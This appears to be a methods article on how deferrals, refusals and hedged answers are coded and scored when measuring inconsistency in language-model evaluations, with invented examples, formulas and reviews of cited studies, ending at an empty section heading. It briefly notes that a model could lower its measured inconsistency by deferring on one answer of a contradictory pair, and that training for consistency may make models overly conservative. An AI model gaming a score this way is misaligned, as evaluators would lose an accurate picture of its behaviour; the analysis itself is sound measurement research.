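# Non-committal answers in language-model evaluations and their effect on measured inconsistency

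## What counts as an answer, and what counts as an inconsistency

To study how a large language model handles moral, political or practical decisions, researchers usually give it a question with a set of possible answers and record which one it picks. Because the output can depend on trivial features of the prompt, they often ask the same question several times, changing only the wording or the order of the options. The inconsistency rate is the share of questions on which the answer changed. Some outputs leave the decision to a human, call the options equally good or refuse to answer, so researchers need a rule for how to count them.

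Here is an invented case. A tenant in a building with a no-pets rule asks to keep a dog and encloses a doctor's letter. A model screens such requests for the landlord. To the question "Do you approve this request?" it outputs "Yes". To the question "Would you say yes to this request?" it outputs "The property manager should decide this one." The "Yes" is a committed answer, because it picks one of the substantive options, here yes and no. The other output picks neither, which makes it non-committal, and since it passes the decision to somebody else it is a deferral. Together they form a mixed pair. (A "Yes" followed by a "No" would be a contradiction.)

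Whether the mixed pair counts as an inconsistency depends on how the evaluator handles non-committal answers. An evaluator who keeps them as a separate category records an inconsistency, because the two outputs fall into different categories. So does an evaluator who checks only whether the model approved the request, because the deferral counts as "not approved". A tenants' group looking for wrongful rejections would count the pair as consistent, because neither output rejects the tenant. An evaluator who discards every output that matches no option has only one answer left, so the item drops out of the data. Adding "answer only yes or no" to the prompt might have prevented the deferral, but we can't tell from the two outputs above what the model would have produced instead.

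### Elicitation, coding and scoring

These evaluators made their choices at three steps. In elicitation, they wrote the prompt and so decided which replies it allowed. In coding, they assigned each output to a category. In scoring, they calculated a rate from those categories.

At the elicitation step, a prompt may offer only substantive options (a forced choice) or add an explicit way to decline (an opt-out). *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about video, compared a prompt with five substantive options to an otherwise identical one with "not enough evidence yet" added as a sixth. On one pool of questions, the score was 0.729 with five options and 0.695 with six. More important here, the sixth option makes it visible in the output whether the model chose to commit, because a guess otherwise looks the same as a firm answer.

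Even within a single study, prompts can differ in whether they allow a non-committal answer. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey respondents, the rating-scale prompt includes a code for "don't know" but the multiple-choice prompt does not. *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes dilemmas, allows "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for some questions and only "yes" or "no" for others. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) let each model analyse a dilemma first, then pressed it for a clear choice where necessary. A difference in the rate of non-committal answers between such prompts may come from the prompts alone.

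The opt-out version doesn't necessarily show the model's real view. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), just adding an extra option can lead a model to abstain on questions it can answer. Forced choice also distorts answers, though researchers disagree about how. *GYROval* (2026) cites opposing findings in its review of work on cultural values.

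Coding comes next, and it is a separate job even when a study folds it into the prompt. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) pulls the two apart. In one of its methods the model answers an open question in its own words, and a second prompt then asks whether that statement expresses a preference for exactly one of the listed options and, if so, which. Other studies code by rule. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) mapped free-text answers to survey scales with rules that were right 97.6% of the time on 127 hand-annotated answers, most of them refusals or invalid answers. (Coders and judge models also make mistakes, and a mistake on one half of a pair can look like a change of answer.)

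The same study called each model repeatedly and computed its main results from the majority answer to each question. This is a reasonable way to summarise a model's opinions, but it removes disagreement between calls from the main results, so the study analyses that variation separately in an appendix. Evaluations usually keep non-committal answers as a third category, merge them with one of the substantive answers, or drop them from both the numerator and the denominator.

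Forced choice changes the text a model produces, while binary scoring leaves the text unchanged and sorts it into two categories afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a table with two columns. Anyone with the saved outputs can undo binary scoring by coding them again with three categories. Undoing forced choice requires running the model again with another prompt, because the model may never have written the deferral or the "it depends". *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that research on people has a similar problem, because a forced comparison records a choice made under conflict or indifference as though it carried the same endorsement as a decisive judgment.

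### Kinds of non-committal answer

So far, "non-committal" has meant any output that picks none of the substantive options. The tenant's request can produce at least seven kinds of output that an evaluator might label non-committal.

| Kind | Example | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | "The property manager should decide this one." | Someone else ought to choose |
| Undecided | "I can't settle on an answer." | The reasons considered so far do not settle the matter |
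| Equal preference | "Approving and rejecting are equally good." | The options tie |
| It depends | "Yes if the letter is genuine, otherwise no." | The answer turns on a missing fact |
| Refusal | "I can't help with tenancy decisions." | The model will not do the task |
| Partial or hedged answer | "There are concerns on both sides, but I lean towards yes." | A weak commitment, or none, depending on the coder |
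| Unparseable output | An empty string, or "Option C" | Nothing about the request |

Non-committal answers differ in what they imply about the model's other answers. "Yes" under one wording and "the options are equally good" under another cannot both be right. But a model can answer "Yes" under one wording and defer under another without contradiction, since it can favour the dog and still hold that the manager should decide. "It depends" implies that the model will commit once someone supplies the missing fact, while a refusal does not.

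Some studies record these differences but drop them in the analysis. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) offered models "Equal Preference" for indifference and "Depends" for contextual uncertainty, then excluded both from its rankings of values. The reason given is fair, since "Depends" may be a sound response to a hard case but does not show which value comes first, as a ranking requires. Indecision raises a similar problem. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a study of kidney allocation, included a third option such as flipping a coin between the two patients. A respondent might pick the coin because the patients seem equally deserving or because the choice is too painful to make, and the recorded answer would be the same.

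Refusals vary at least as much. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted refusals by the reason the model gives: no reason, a lack of ability, the developer's policy, or the wrongness of the request. Only the last reason expresses a moral judgment. If the question is whether an act is permissible, a refusal because the act is wrong comes close to a "No", while a refusal because the model can't access a file doesn't indicate either answer. Across 16 models and 200 harmful requests, most models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds. That finding may not hold for ordinary dilemmas, where the request itself is usually harmless, but the coding rule Li and colleagues used still applies. They classified a response by what it delivers rather than by what it announces, since a model can announce a refusal and then do the task anyway.

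Hedged answers fall between answering and abstaining. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models questions with two contradictory documents and used separate labels for answers that mention the contradiction but lean towards one document and answers that stay unresolved. Broader definitions group such cases together. In their literature survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), Wen, Yao and colleagues define abstention as a refusal to answer but treat it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty, giving several perspectives without a preference, and declining on grounds of harm. Their formal version assigns each response a number from 0 (an answer) to 1 (full abstention), and they note that some systems use a threshold to classify partial abstention as yes or no. Under the similarly broad judge prompt of *AbstentionBench* (2025), pointing out a problem with the user's question can count as abstention.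 An "abstention rate" based on definitions like these may therefore combine several rows of the table.

Unparseable output should not count as evidence of reluctance, but evaluations can easily count it that way. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports, from informal inspection, that many apparent refusals were failures to follow the requested format. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) checks separately for refusals and apologies and for answers that match no listed option. None of the tested models refused when its prompts asked for output in JSON, a structured data format, so the refusal rate there depended partly on the formatting instructions.

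An answer's label can be misleading. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) audits a benchmark on cultural norms in which the third answer means that the norm does not apply to the situation, not that the model is undecided. Defining that answer in the prompt raised the rate at which models correctly gave it by 0.333 when the prompt also contained the relevant rule. It also lowered accuracy on the yes and no items by 0.130, so the gain came partly at the expense of correct committed answers.

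### Comparisons that test consistency

Measuring inconsistency also requires a set of conditions that should not change the answer. The simplest is to repeat the same prompt. The answer can still vary because models usually choose each word with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small models 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and coded every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18 to 28% of the requests. One request for a copyrighted passage produced ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Refusals have to be counted here because they are one of the outcomes under study.

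Repeating a prompt can also settle which answer to attribute to a model. For eight of its scenarios, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) added six repetitions of the prompt to the original six.

Paraphrase tests change a question's wording but keep its meaning, while order tests swap the options. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses both, combining three question templates with two option orders to make six forms. Depending on the template, the model must choose A or B, repeat its preferred option word for word, or answer yes or no to whether it prefers the first action over the second.

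That last template, with the actions swapped, works much like a negation test, in which a consistent model has to change its reply. If "Do you approve?" gets a yes, "Do you reject?" should get a no. Deferral has no opposite, which causes a problem when evaluators merge it with another answer. Suppose a model defers on both questions and the evaluator records deferrals as "no". The test then counts the two "no" answers as a contradiction, even though the model gave the same reply both times.

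The loosest comparison is between a stated value and a choice in a scenario. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) pairs two questions about the same situation: "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" Mahajan and colleagues compare the values a model ranks highest in the abstract with those its choices favour in concrete dilemmas. It is less clear here that the two answers should agree. If a model answers that reporting is right but defers when asked to report, the difference may reflect a sensible view of its own authority. A mixed pair is therefore weaker evidence of instability here than under paraphrase.

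### Question-form consistency

The survey by Scherrer and colleagues is worth following in detail, because it defined its consistency measure exactly and documented what happened to outputs that matched no option. The survey put 687 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, each with two possible actions, to 28 models of the time. For every scenario and question form the researchers sampled several outputs (five in clear-cut scenarios, ten in ambiguous ones), mapped each to an action, and took the frequencies as a probability distribution $p_z$ over the two actions, where $z$ is the question form. With $\bar p$ the average of the six distributions, question-form consistency is

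$$1-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z}\mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,\bar p)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. If wording and order make no difference, every term is zero and the score is 1. A separate measure records how uncertain the model is within each form. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, explain the distinction with a model that always picks the first option, which makes it certain but inconsistent. A model that picks at random under every form is uncertain, but it still gets a consistency score of 1.

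The distribution has only two outcomes, so it cannot represent a deferral. Some models did defer, with sentences such as "Please choose the action you feel is best". To elicit a preference from them, the researchers made the question a forced choice by adding instructions that limited the answer vocabulary and forbade openings such as "I cannot". They coded answers by checking for exact matches, then common variants, then matches on word stems. In scoring, they excluded invalid answers, and where a model gave no valid answer to a scenario under one form, they set the probability of each action to 0.5. The paper tallies refusals separately from invalid answers and does not explicitly say that the exclusion covers both, but it probably does, because a refusal matches neither action.

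The 0.5 rule has some odd effects. Take an ambiguous scenario in which a model always picks action 1 under five of the six forms, and vary what happens under the sixth. Working the formula through with logarithms to base 2 (the base that fits the paper's own uncertainty threshold) gives these scores:

| Ten samples under the sixth form | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Action 1 ten times | 1.00 |
| Nine refusals, action 1 once | 1.00 |
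| Ten refusals | 0.75 |
| Action 2 ten times | 0.35 |

A single valid answer among nine refusals moves the score by a quarter of the scale. A model that refused every time under all six forms would score a perfect 1.00 for consistency and the maximum for uncertainty, the same as a model that chose its answers by flipping a coin.

This probably had very little effect on the published results for most models, since their rates of invalid answers stayed around 1% or below. Refusals in the ambiguous scenarios were more common for five models, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and Google's text-bison-001, so their consistency scores deserve more caution. The instructions had a larger effect because they discouraged non-committal replies. The survey's data therefore cannot show how consistently these models would have deferred if the prompt had allowed it.

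## How the scoring rule changes the inconsistency rate

Scherrer and colleagues left invalid answers out of their calculation, and other evaluators treat such outputs differently. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that the landlord's model from the first example screens 100 requests, and that an evaluator puts each request to it twice, in two wordings with the same meaning. The evaluator codes every output as "yes", "no" or "undecided", where "undecided" covers all kinds of non-committal answer. These are the invented results:

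| Pair of answers | Requests |
|---|---|
| yes, yes | 40 |
| no, no | 20 |
| yes, no | 6 |
| yes, undecided | 14 |
| no, undecided | 10 |
| undecided, undecided | 10 |

The order within a pair doesn't matter yet, so "yes, no" includes requests that got the "no" first. Five scoring rules give five different rates:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way scoring | (6 + 14 + 10) / 100 | 30% |
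| Merging undecided into no | (6 + 14) / 100 | 20% |
| Merging undecided into yes | (6 + 10) / 100 | 16% |
| Dropping | 6 / 66 | 9.1% |
| Contradictions over all pairs | 6 / 100 | 6% |

The highest rate is five times the lowest, even though the outputs are the same. Each rate answers a different question. A landlord who wants to know how often the wording determines whether a tenant is approved needs the 20%. A tenants' group looking for rejections needs the 16%. Dropping non-committal answers gives how often the model reversed itself when it took a side both times. If a paper reports an "inconsistency rate" without stating the scoring rule, readers can't tell which of these rates it is.

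Let $m$ be the number of pairs with two committed answers (66 here), $c$ the number of contradictions among them (6), $d$ the number of mixed pairs (24) and $u$ the number of pairs with two undecided answers (10). The total is $n=m+d+u$. Three-way scoring gives an inconsistency rate of $(c+d)/n$, and dropping every pair with an undecided answer gives $c/m$.

### Merging can only lower the rate

Merging applies a function $f$ to every label. If undecided is merged into no, then $f(\text{undecided})=\text{no}$, while yes and no keep their labels. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, if $a=b$, then $f(a)=f(b)$, so pairs that matched before merging still match. A pair that differed may now match, as undecided and no do in this example. The denominator stays at $n$, so the inconsistency rate can fall or stay the same, but cannot rise.

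Merging two answer categories removes the pairs split between them from the count. Merging undecided into no removes the 10 no–undecided pairs, and merging it into yes removes the 14 yes–undecided pairs. Each pair with one undecided answer disappears under exactly one of the two merges, so the two merged rates always add up to the three-way rate plus the contradiction rate (20 + 16 = 30 + 6).

Counting deferrals as "no" can remove all of the measured inconsistency. If a model answered "no" to one wording and deferred on the other for all 100 requests, the inconsistency rate would be 100% under three-way scoring and 0% once deferrals were counted as "no".

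The same proof applies to longer series. If an evaluator asks a question six times and calls the item inconsistent when any label differs, six equal labels remain equal after merging. A similar result holds for the question-form consistency of Scherrer and colleagues, because pooling two outcomes can never increase a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a version of that measure kept deferral as a third outcome, merging the deferrals into one of the actions could not lower the consistency score.

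All of this assumes fixed outputs, so merging can't explain a rate that goes up after an evaluator removes the opt-out from the prompt.

### Dropping can raise it

Dropping changes the denominator too, so it can move the rate in either direction. In the table above, it cut the rate from 30% to 9.1%. Suppose a second invented model is undecided far more often, and consistently so: of 100 requests, 10 get two yeses, 10 get two noes, 10 get one of each, and 70 get two undecided answers. Under three-way scoring, the answer changes in 10 of 100 pairs, or 10%. Dropping removes the 70 undecided pairs, which leaves 10 changes in 30 pairs, or 33.3%.

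The condition for dropping to give the higher rate follows in a few lines:

$$\frac{c}{m}>\frac{c+d}{m+d+u}$$

$$c(m+d+u)>m(c+d)$$

$$c\,u>d\,(m-c)$$

The first step multiplies both sides by the denominators, which requires $m>0$, and the second cancels $cm$ and collects the terms in $d$. The second model meets the resulting condition, since $10\times70=700$ is greater than $0\times20=0$. The first does not, since $6\times10=60$ is less than $24\times60=1{,}440$. It has 10 doubly undecided pairs and would need more than 240 for dropping to make it look worse than three-way scoring does.

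The dropped pairs have an inconsistency rate of $d/(d+u)$, and dropping them raises the overall rate exactly when this is below $c/m$. Dropping therefore makes a model that switches between committing and deferring look more consistent, and one that defers steadily look less consistent.

Whether the penalty is fair depends on how the rate is used. Suppose a third model gives the same answers as the second on the 30 committed requests but answers "yes" twice to each of the other 70. Three-way scoring gives both models an inconsistency rate of 10%. Dropping non-committal answers gives the second model 33.3% and the third 10%. A landlord who reads only the committed answers would find the second model less dependable, because a third of its committed pairs conflict. But anyone comparing the two models on the same workload would be misled by the 33.3% and 10% rates, because the first covers only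 30 requests and the other covers all 100.

The distortion grows when an evaluator compares more than two conditions and drops individual non-committal answers instead of whole pairs. If a model answers "yes" under one condition and defers under five others, only the "yes" remains, and the item counts as perfectly consistent because there is no other answer to compare it with.

### What a forced choice might have shown

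Some evaluators would rather know what the model would have answered without the chance to defer. The saved outputs cannot settle that, but they do limit it if one assumes that every committed answer would have stayed the same. Under that assumption the 6 contradictions remain, and so do the 60 agreements between committed answers. Each of the 24 mixed pairs could turn into an agreement or a contradiction, depending on what replaces the undecided answer, and so could each of the 10 doubly undecided pairs. The forced-choice rate therefore lies between

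$$\frac{c}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{c+d+u}{n},$$

which is 6% to 40% for the first model and 10% to 80% for the second. If a coin decided every replacement, half of the 34 open pairs would end in contradiction, and the first model's expected rate would be 23%.

Merging is one guess within these bounds. An evaluator who merges "undecided" into "no" in effect assumes that the model would have said "no" every time it deferred. That may suit a study of approvals, but it is an arbitrary prediction of how the model would answer if forced to choose. It also counts every pair with two undecided answers as consistent, which is the most favourable guess possible for those pairs.

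The bounds also assume that a forced-choice prompt would leave committed answers unchanged. This may be false, since changing a prompt's wording can change those answers. The earlier work on abstention prompts found that adding an opt-out sometimes leads models to abstain on questions they can answer, so removing one may change other answers as well as replace the abstentions. If the new prompt changes committed answers in $k$ of the pairs, the first model's bounds widen to between $6-k$ and $40+k$ per cent (never below 0 or above 100). With $k=5$, that is 1% to 45%. If $k$ is unknown, the saved outputs hardly constrain the forced-choice rate, and the only way to determine it is to run the model again.

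### Chance and the number of categories

A model that picks labels uniformly at random has an inconsistency rate of 50% with two labels, two thirds with three, and $1-1/k$ with $k$, because its second answer matches its first with probability $1/k$. A raw rate of 30% is therefore a better result with three labels than with two.

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's $S$, a coefficient for agreement between annotators, corrects for this. If $A$ is the observed share of matching pairs,

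$$S=\frac{A-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

Random labelling scores 0 on average and perfect agreement scores 1. An inconsistency rate of 30% gives $S=0.55$ with three categories and 0.40 with two. Other measures of variability also depend on the number of categories. The benchmark *TrolleyBench* follows up moral dilemmas with clarifying and contradictory questions, collects yes/no answers, and computes an inconsistency score from their entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. The maximum entropy is 1 bit with two categories and about 1.58 bits with three, so an unscaled entropy score would shift if such a benchmark added "undecided".

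Real labels are rarely equally common, and Cohen's kappa takes that into account. *WordNet-feelings* (2018), a study in which annotators sorted word senses by the feelings they express, gives the formula as

$$\kappa=\frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the observed agreement and $P(E)$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each category occurs. The annotators in that study agreed on 71.4% of cases across ten categories, but kappa was only 0.494. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 43%, whereas ten equally common categories would give 10%. When one category is very common, two annotators will often both choose it by chance, and kappa falls accordingly.

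For the landlord's model, assume that each kind of unequal pair splits evenly between the two orders. Then 50% of the answers under each wording are yes, 28% are no and 22% are undecided. This gives the following values:

| Scoring | Raw inconsistency | Chance agreement $P(E)$ | $\kappa$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 30% | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Undecided merged into no | 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
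| Undecided merged into yes | 16% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Yes and no merged into "committed" | 24% | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Dropping | 9.1% | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Counting non-committal answers as yes gives a lower raw inconsistency rate than counting them as no. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is almost the same under both rules, because counting them as yes puts 72% of the answers in one category and so makes more of them match by chance.

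The fourth row is a merge that evaluators seldom report, which records only whether the model took a side each time. The raw inconsistency rate drops from 30% to 24%, as the proof requires, but kappa also drops, from 0.52 to 0.30, which indicates worse consistency. Warrens (2010) gives the general result in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*. For $S$, *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) proves that at least one merge always raises the value, and that the value rises when there was considerable disagreement between the merged categories. The table fits this pattern, since $S$ rises when the merge absorbs the 14 or the 10 mixed pairs and falls when it absorbs only the 6 contradictions.

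Kappa can understate a model's consistency when nearly all its answers are the same. Suppose a model approves 96 of 100 requests under both wordings, 2 under only the first, and 2 under only the second. Its answers agree 96% of the time, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero, while $S$ is 0.92. If nearly all the requests deserved approval, a kappa near zero would be a strange description of this model. A sensible report would give the raw rate, the number of categories, and how often each occurred, and add a chance-corrected figure for comparisons between formats.

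### Negated questions

So far both wordings had the same meaning, and a consistent model should give the same label twice. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, call this an invariance. They distinguish it from an equivariance, where a change to the question should produce a matching change in the answer:

$$f(g(x))=g'(f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the question, $g$ the change to the question and $g'$ the change that the answer should undergo. For a negated question, $g$ turns "Do you approve?" into "Do you reject?", and $g'$ swaps yes and no but leaves undecided as it is. The evaluator applies the swap to the second answer and then compares:

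| "Do you approve?" | "Do you reject?" | Second answer after the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | consistent |
| yes | yes | no | contradiction |
| yes | undecided | undecided | mixed pair |
| undecided | undecided | undecided | consistent |

For factual statements, Pres and colleagues require a model's answers to two contradictory statements to contradict each other. This works when the answers are true and false, and it reflects the idea that a model that learns a new fact should also reject whatever conflicts with it. But if the model may defer, the same rule would wrongly count two deferrals as a failure, since "undecided" does not contradict "undecided".

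An evaluator who wants to merge can avoid the false contradictions between deferrals by swapping first. For example, if the second invented model's second answers came from the negated question, swapping and then merging undecided into no would give a rate of 10%, while merging first would give 80%. Merging first counts "undecided" as a no on one question and, in effect, as a yes on the other, so the model's 70 doubly undecided pairs become contradictions. This is consistent with the proof about merging, which assumes that both answers in a pair are relabelled the same way.

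Even with the right order, the swap assumes that approving and rejecting are the only options. A model's "no" to both questions may reflect a third option, such as the landlord asking for a second letter, and in that case the apparent contradiction is a flaw in the pair of questions.

### Whether a mixed pair is an inconsistency at all

The arithmetic leaves open how much a mixed pair should count. Give each one a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the rate becomes

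$$\frac{c+w\,d}{n}.$$

The first model's inconsistency rate is 6% with $w=0$, 18% with $w=0.5$, and 30% with $w=1$. The 18% is also the average of the two merged rates. Researchers in effect disagree about what $w$ should be.

A "yes" and a deferral do not contradict each other, so logic alone gives a mixed pair a weight of zero. Arguments for consistency that rest on non-contradiction therefore do not apply to mixed pairs. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models hold consistent beliefs on value-laden questions, argues that an agent which endorses contradictory beliefs has no functional value system to align. It allows that someone can rank democracy above monarchy in one setting and below it in another, and treats the conflict as irrational only when both claims concern the same country at the same time. But a model that ranks democracy above monarchy once and declines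 to rank them the next time has not endorsed a contradiction.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) keeps the ethical stance in the prompt fixed, varies the scenario slightly, and translates the model's free text into logical form to check for inconsistencies. It reports significant inconsistency in several leading models and treats this as a foundational challenge for trustworthy AI. Such a check would flag a "yes" paired with a deferral only if the translation gave the deferral a meaning that conflicts with "yes", such as "it is wrong to approve without the manager".

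The argument for a positive weight is based on how the model treats people. Suppose two tenants send a landlord's model the same request to keep a dog, in slightly different words. The model lets one tenant keep the dog and refers the other to the manager, who takes a week to reply. The two answers don't contradict each other, but the model has treated like cases differently, and the second tenant has a fair complaint.

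Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, built a measure on this idea. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice of whether to take an action. In one scenario, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak. Its instructions require it to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate intervention will prevent a spill. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran each combination 100 times. They did not prescribe a right answer in these ambiguous cases, and a model that always waits for a human scores as well on decisiveness as one that always intervenes.

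Their score for decisiveness shows how this works. If a model takes the action in a share $\bar p_j$ of runs at severity level $j$, then, with $J$ levels,

$$D=1-\frac{4}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j).$$

Two runs drawn at random from the same level disagree with probability $2\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)$, so $D$ is the $S$ coefficient for two categories, averaged over the levels. A model that always waits scores 1, one that waits in 90% of its runs scores 0.64, and one that acts in half its runs scores 0. A separate stability score measures how much the rate of action varies between paraphrases. A model that always acted under three of the paraphrases and always waited under the other two would have a stability score close to zero.

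For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone changed the rate of action by more than 50 percentage points at some severity level in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from a binary score that records only whether the model took the specified action, so waiting, refusing and asking a question all count as not acting. Scoring those responses separately could have revealed more variation but not less, because it would also count shifts from one to another.

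It is less clear how far this supports counting mixed pairs elsewhere. Libert and colleagues chose decisions under time pressure in which waiting has consequences, so switching between acting and waiting means switching between two real courses of action. Deferring on a survey question may have no consequences. The study also used only three scenarios, and the researchers warn that models trained to score well on their measures might follow rules rigidly.

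In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency is sometimes justified and desirable under each. They propose treating consistency as a defeasible norm, under which a model should be consistent by default but may depart from this when a recognisable moral or contextual reason justifies it and the model makes that reason transparent. They argue that benchmarks that treat consistency as an unqualified good are misguided and may do harm. They favour alignment work that respects a plurality of values and examines the process behind an answer, and they sketch a benchmark format that allows for legitimate inconsistency.

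Some mixed pairs fit this description well. In the earlier case, for example, the model answers that reporting is right but defers when asked to report. If the reason it gives is its lack of authority, the change of answer is easy to defend, and a high $w$ would penalise good judgment.

Paraphrases differ because the evaluator writes them to keep every morally relevant feature the same, which leaves no contextual reason for a different answer. A defender of the model could reply that approving and deferring may both be permissible, so switching between them wrongs nobody. That reply has some force for a single tenant, but less for a landlord who must predict what the model will do. An unexplained switch also fails the transparency condition that Stenseke and colleagues set. Their argument therefore does little to justify mixed pairs under paraphrase, provided the paraphrase preserves the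 meaning.

On the other side, Pres and colleagues do not want models to be perfectly consistent either (Itamar Pres is a co-author of both position papers). They also warn that optimising for consistency may make a model overly conservative, so that it would "trivially avoid contradiction". In the first invented table, changing one answer in each of the 6 contradictions to "undecided" reduces both the contradiction rate and the dropped rate to zero, while the rate under three-way scoring is still 30%. This is a practical reason to give mixed pairs some weight, because otherwise a model can improve its score by deferring on one answer in a pair.

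Three-way scoring also has a loophole, since a model that defers on everything gets a perfect 0%. Pres and colleagues suggest training for consistency jointly with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers. The nearest equivalent for an evaluator is to publish the deferral rate beside the inconsistency rate. Publishing the counts of all six kinds of pair is better still, because readers who disagree about $w$ can then calculate their own inconsistency rate.

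## Studies that score the same outputs in several ways

The invented tables show that a scoring rule can change an inconsistency rate a great deal, but they can't show how much it matters for real models. That depends on how often a model gives non-committal answers, and to which items. An evaluator can measure the effect by scoring one set of saved outputs under several rules. Because the outputs are the same each time, any difference between the rates comes from the scoring rule.

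A study that also changes the prompt can't separate the effect of what models write from the effect of which answers are counted. Mahajan and colleagues, for example, found that the match between models' stated values and their choices depended heavily on which prompts allowed neutral answers. The rankings excluded those answers, so the new prompts changed both what the models wrote and which answers were counted. The correlations don't show how much each change contributed.

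Other studies keep the outputs but give them to a second judge model or to human coders. The tested model still can't cause a difference between the results, but the coders may disagree about what a text means, even when they use the same categories.

### Refusal, partial help and compliance

Larsen's study of 876 harmful requests also compares scoring rules. It tested four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) under 20 sampling settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the responses REFUSE, PARTIAL (limited information with caveats or warnings) or COMPLY.

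The arithmetic is the same for PARTIAL as for "undecided" in the landlord example, although a partial answer gives the user something, while a deferral leaves the decision unmade.

Larsen merged PARTIAL into each of the other two labels in turn. These are the averages over the four models:

| Scoring rule | Label changed at least once | Fewer than 16 of 20 labels agree | Mean share of the commonest label |
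|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 24.9% | 10.2% | 0.946 |
| PARTIAL merged into COMPLY | 17.8% | 5.3% | 0.968 |
| PARTIAL merged into REFUSE | 11.4% | 4.8% | 0.976 |

Both merges lower the rate of change, as the proof about merging requires, but the proof doesn't determine the size of the drop. One merge removes more than a quarter of the changes and the other removes more than half.

The three rates also reveal what kind of change took place. If a request produced only refusals and partial answers, merging PARTIAL into REFUSE makes all its labels equal, while merging PARTIAL into COMPLY leaves it split. The requests that disappear under the first merge are therefore exactly those that varied between refusal and partial help, and they make up 24.9 − 11.4 = 13.5% of the total. By the same reasoning, 24.9 − 17.8 = 7.1% varied only between partial help and compliance. The rest produced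 at least one full refusal and one full compliance. (This is arithmetic from Larsen's averages; the study does not report the breakdown.)

| Labels that the request received | Share of all requests | Share of requests that changed |
|---|---|---|
| REFUSE and PARTIAL only | 13.5% | 54% |
| PARTIAL and COMPLY only | 7.1% | 29% |
| REFUSE and COMPLY, with or without PARTIAL | 4.3% | 17% |

Safety decisions flipped on a quarter of harmful requests, but the model switched between refusing and fully complying on only about one request in 23. The other changes were smaller, though they may still matter because partial help with a harmful request can be harmful. Readers will probably assume the headline rate counts only full reversals, so an evaluator should say which kind of change it counts. The sampling settings decided whether the model fully refused on 17.8% of requests and whether it fully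 complied on 11.4%.

These rates cannot be compared with rates based on pairs of answers, because each request got 20 responses and a single different label counts as a change. A request with 19 refusals and one partial answer is included in the 24.9%, although two of its responses picked at random would differ only 10% of the time. The stricter measure in the table requires at least five of the 20 labels to differ from the most common one. On that measure, the two merges give nearly equal rates, 5.3% and 4.8%, probably because many requests in the largest group got mostly refusals and only a few partial answers.

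Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual requests. Larsen gives the label counts for three unstable requests, which makes it possible to score them again:

| REFUSE / PARTIAL / COMPLY | Three categories | PARTIAL merged into COMPLY | PARTIAL merged into REFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 11 / 7 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 / 9 / 8 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 10 / 7 / 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

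Each entry is the share of the most common label, and Larsen calls a request unstable if that share is below 0.8. All three requests are stable under one merge and unstable under the other. Two evaluators could both report that about 5% of requests are unstable but be counting rather different requests.

The split between the kinds of change probably also depends on the requests. Larsen sorted them by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Copyright requests are easy to answer in part, since a model can offer a summary or a short excerpt instead of the full text. A test set without such requests might produce far fewer partial answers, and the choice of merge would then matter less. Larsen also warns that larger or closed models may behave differently from these four.

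### The same responses under a second judge

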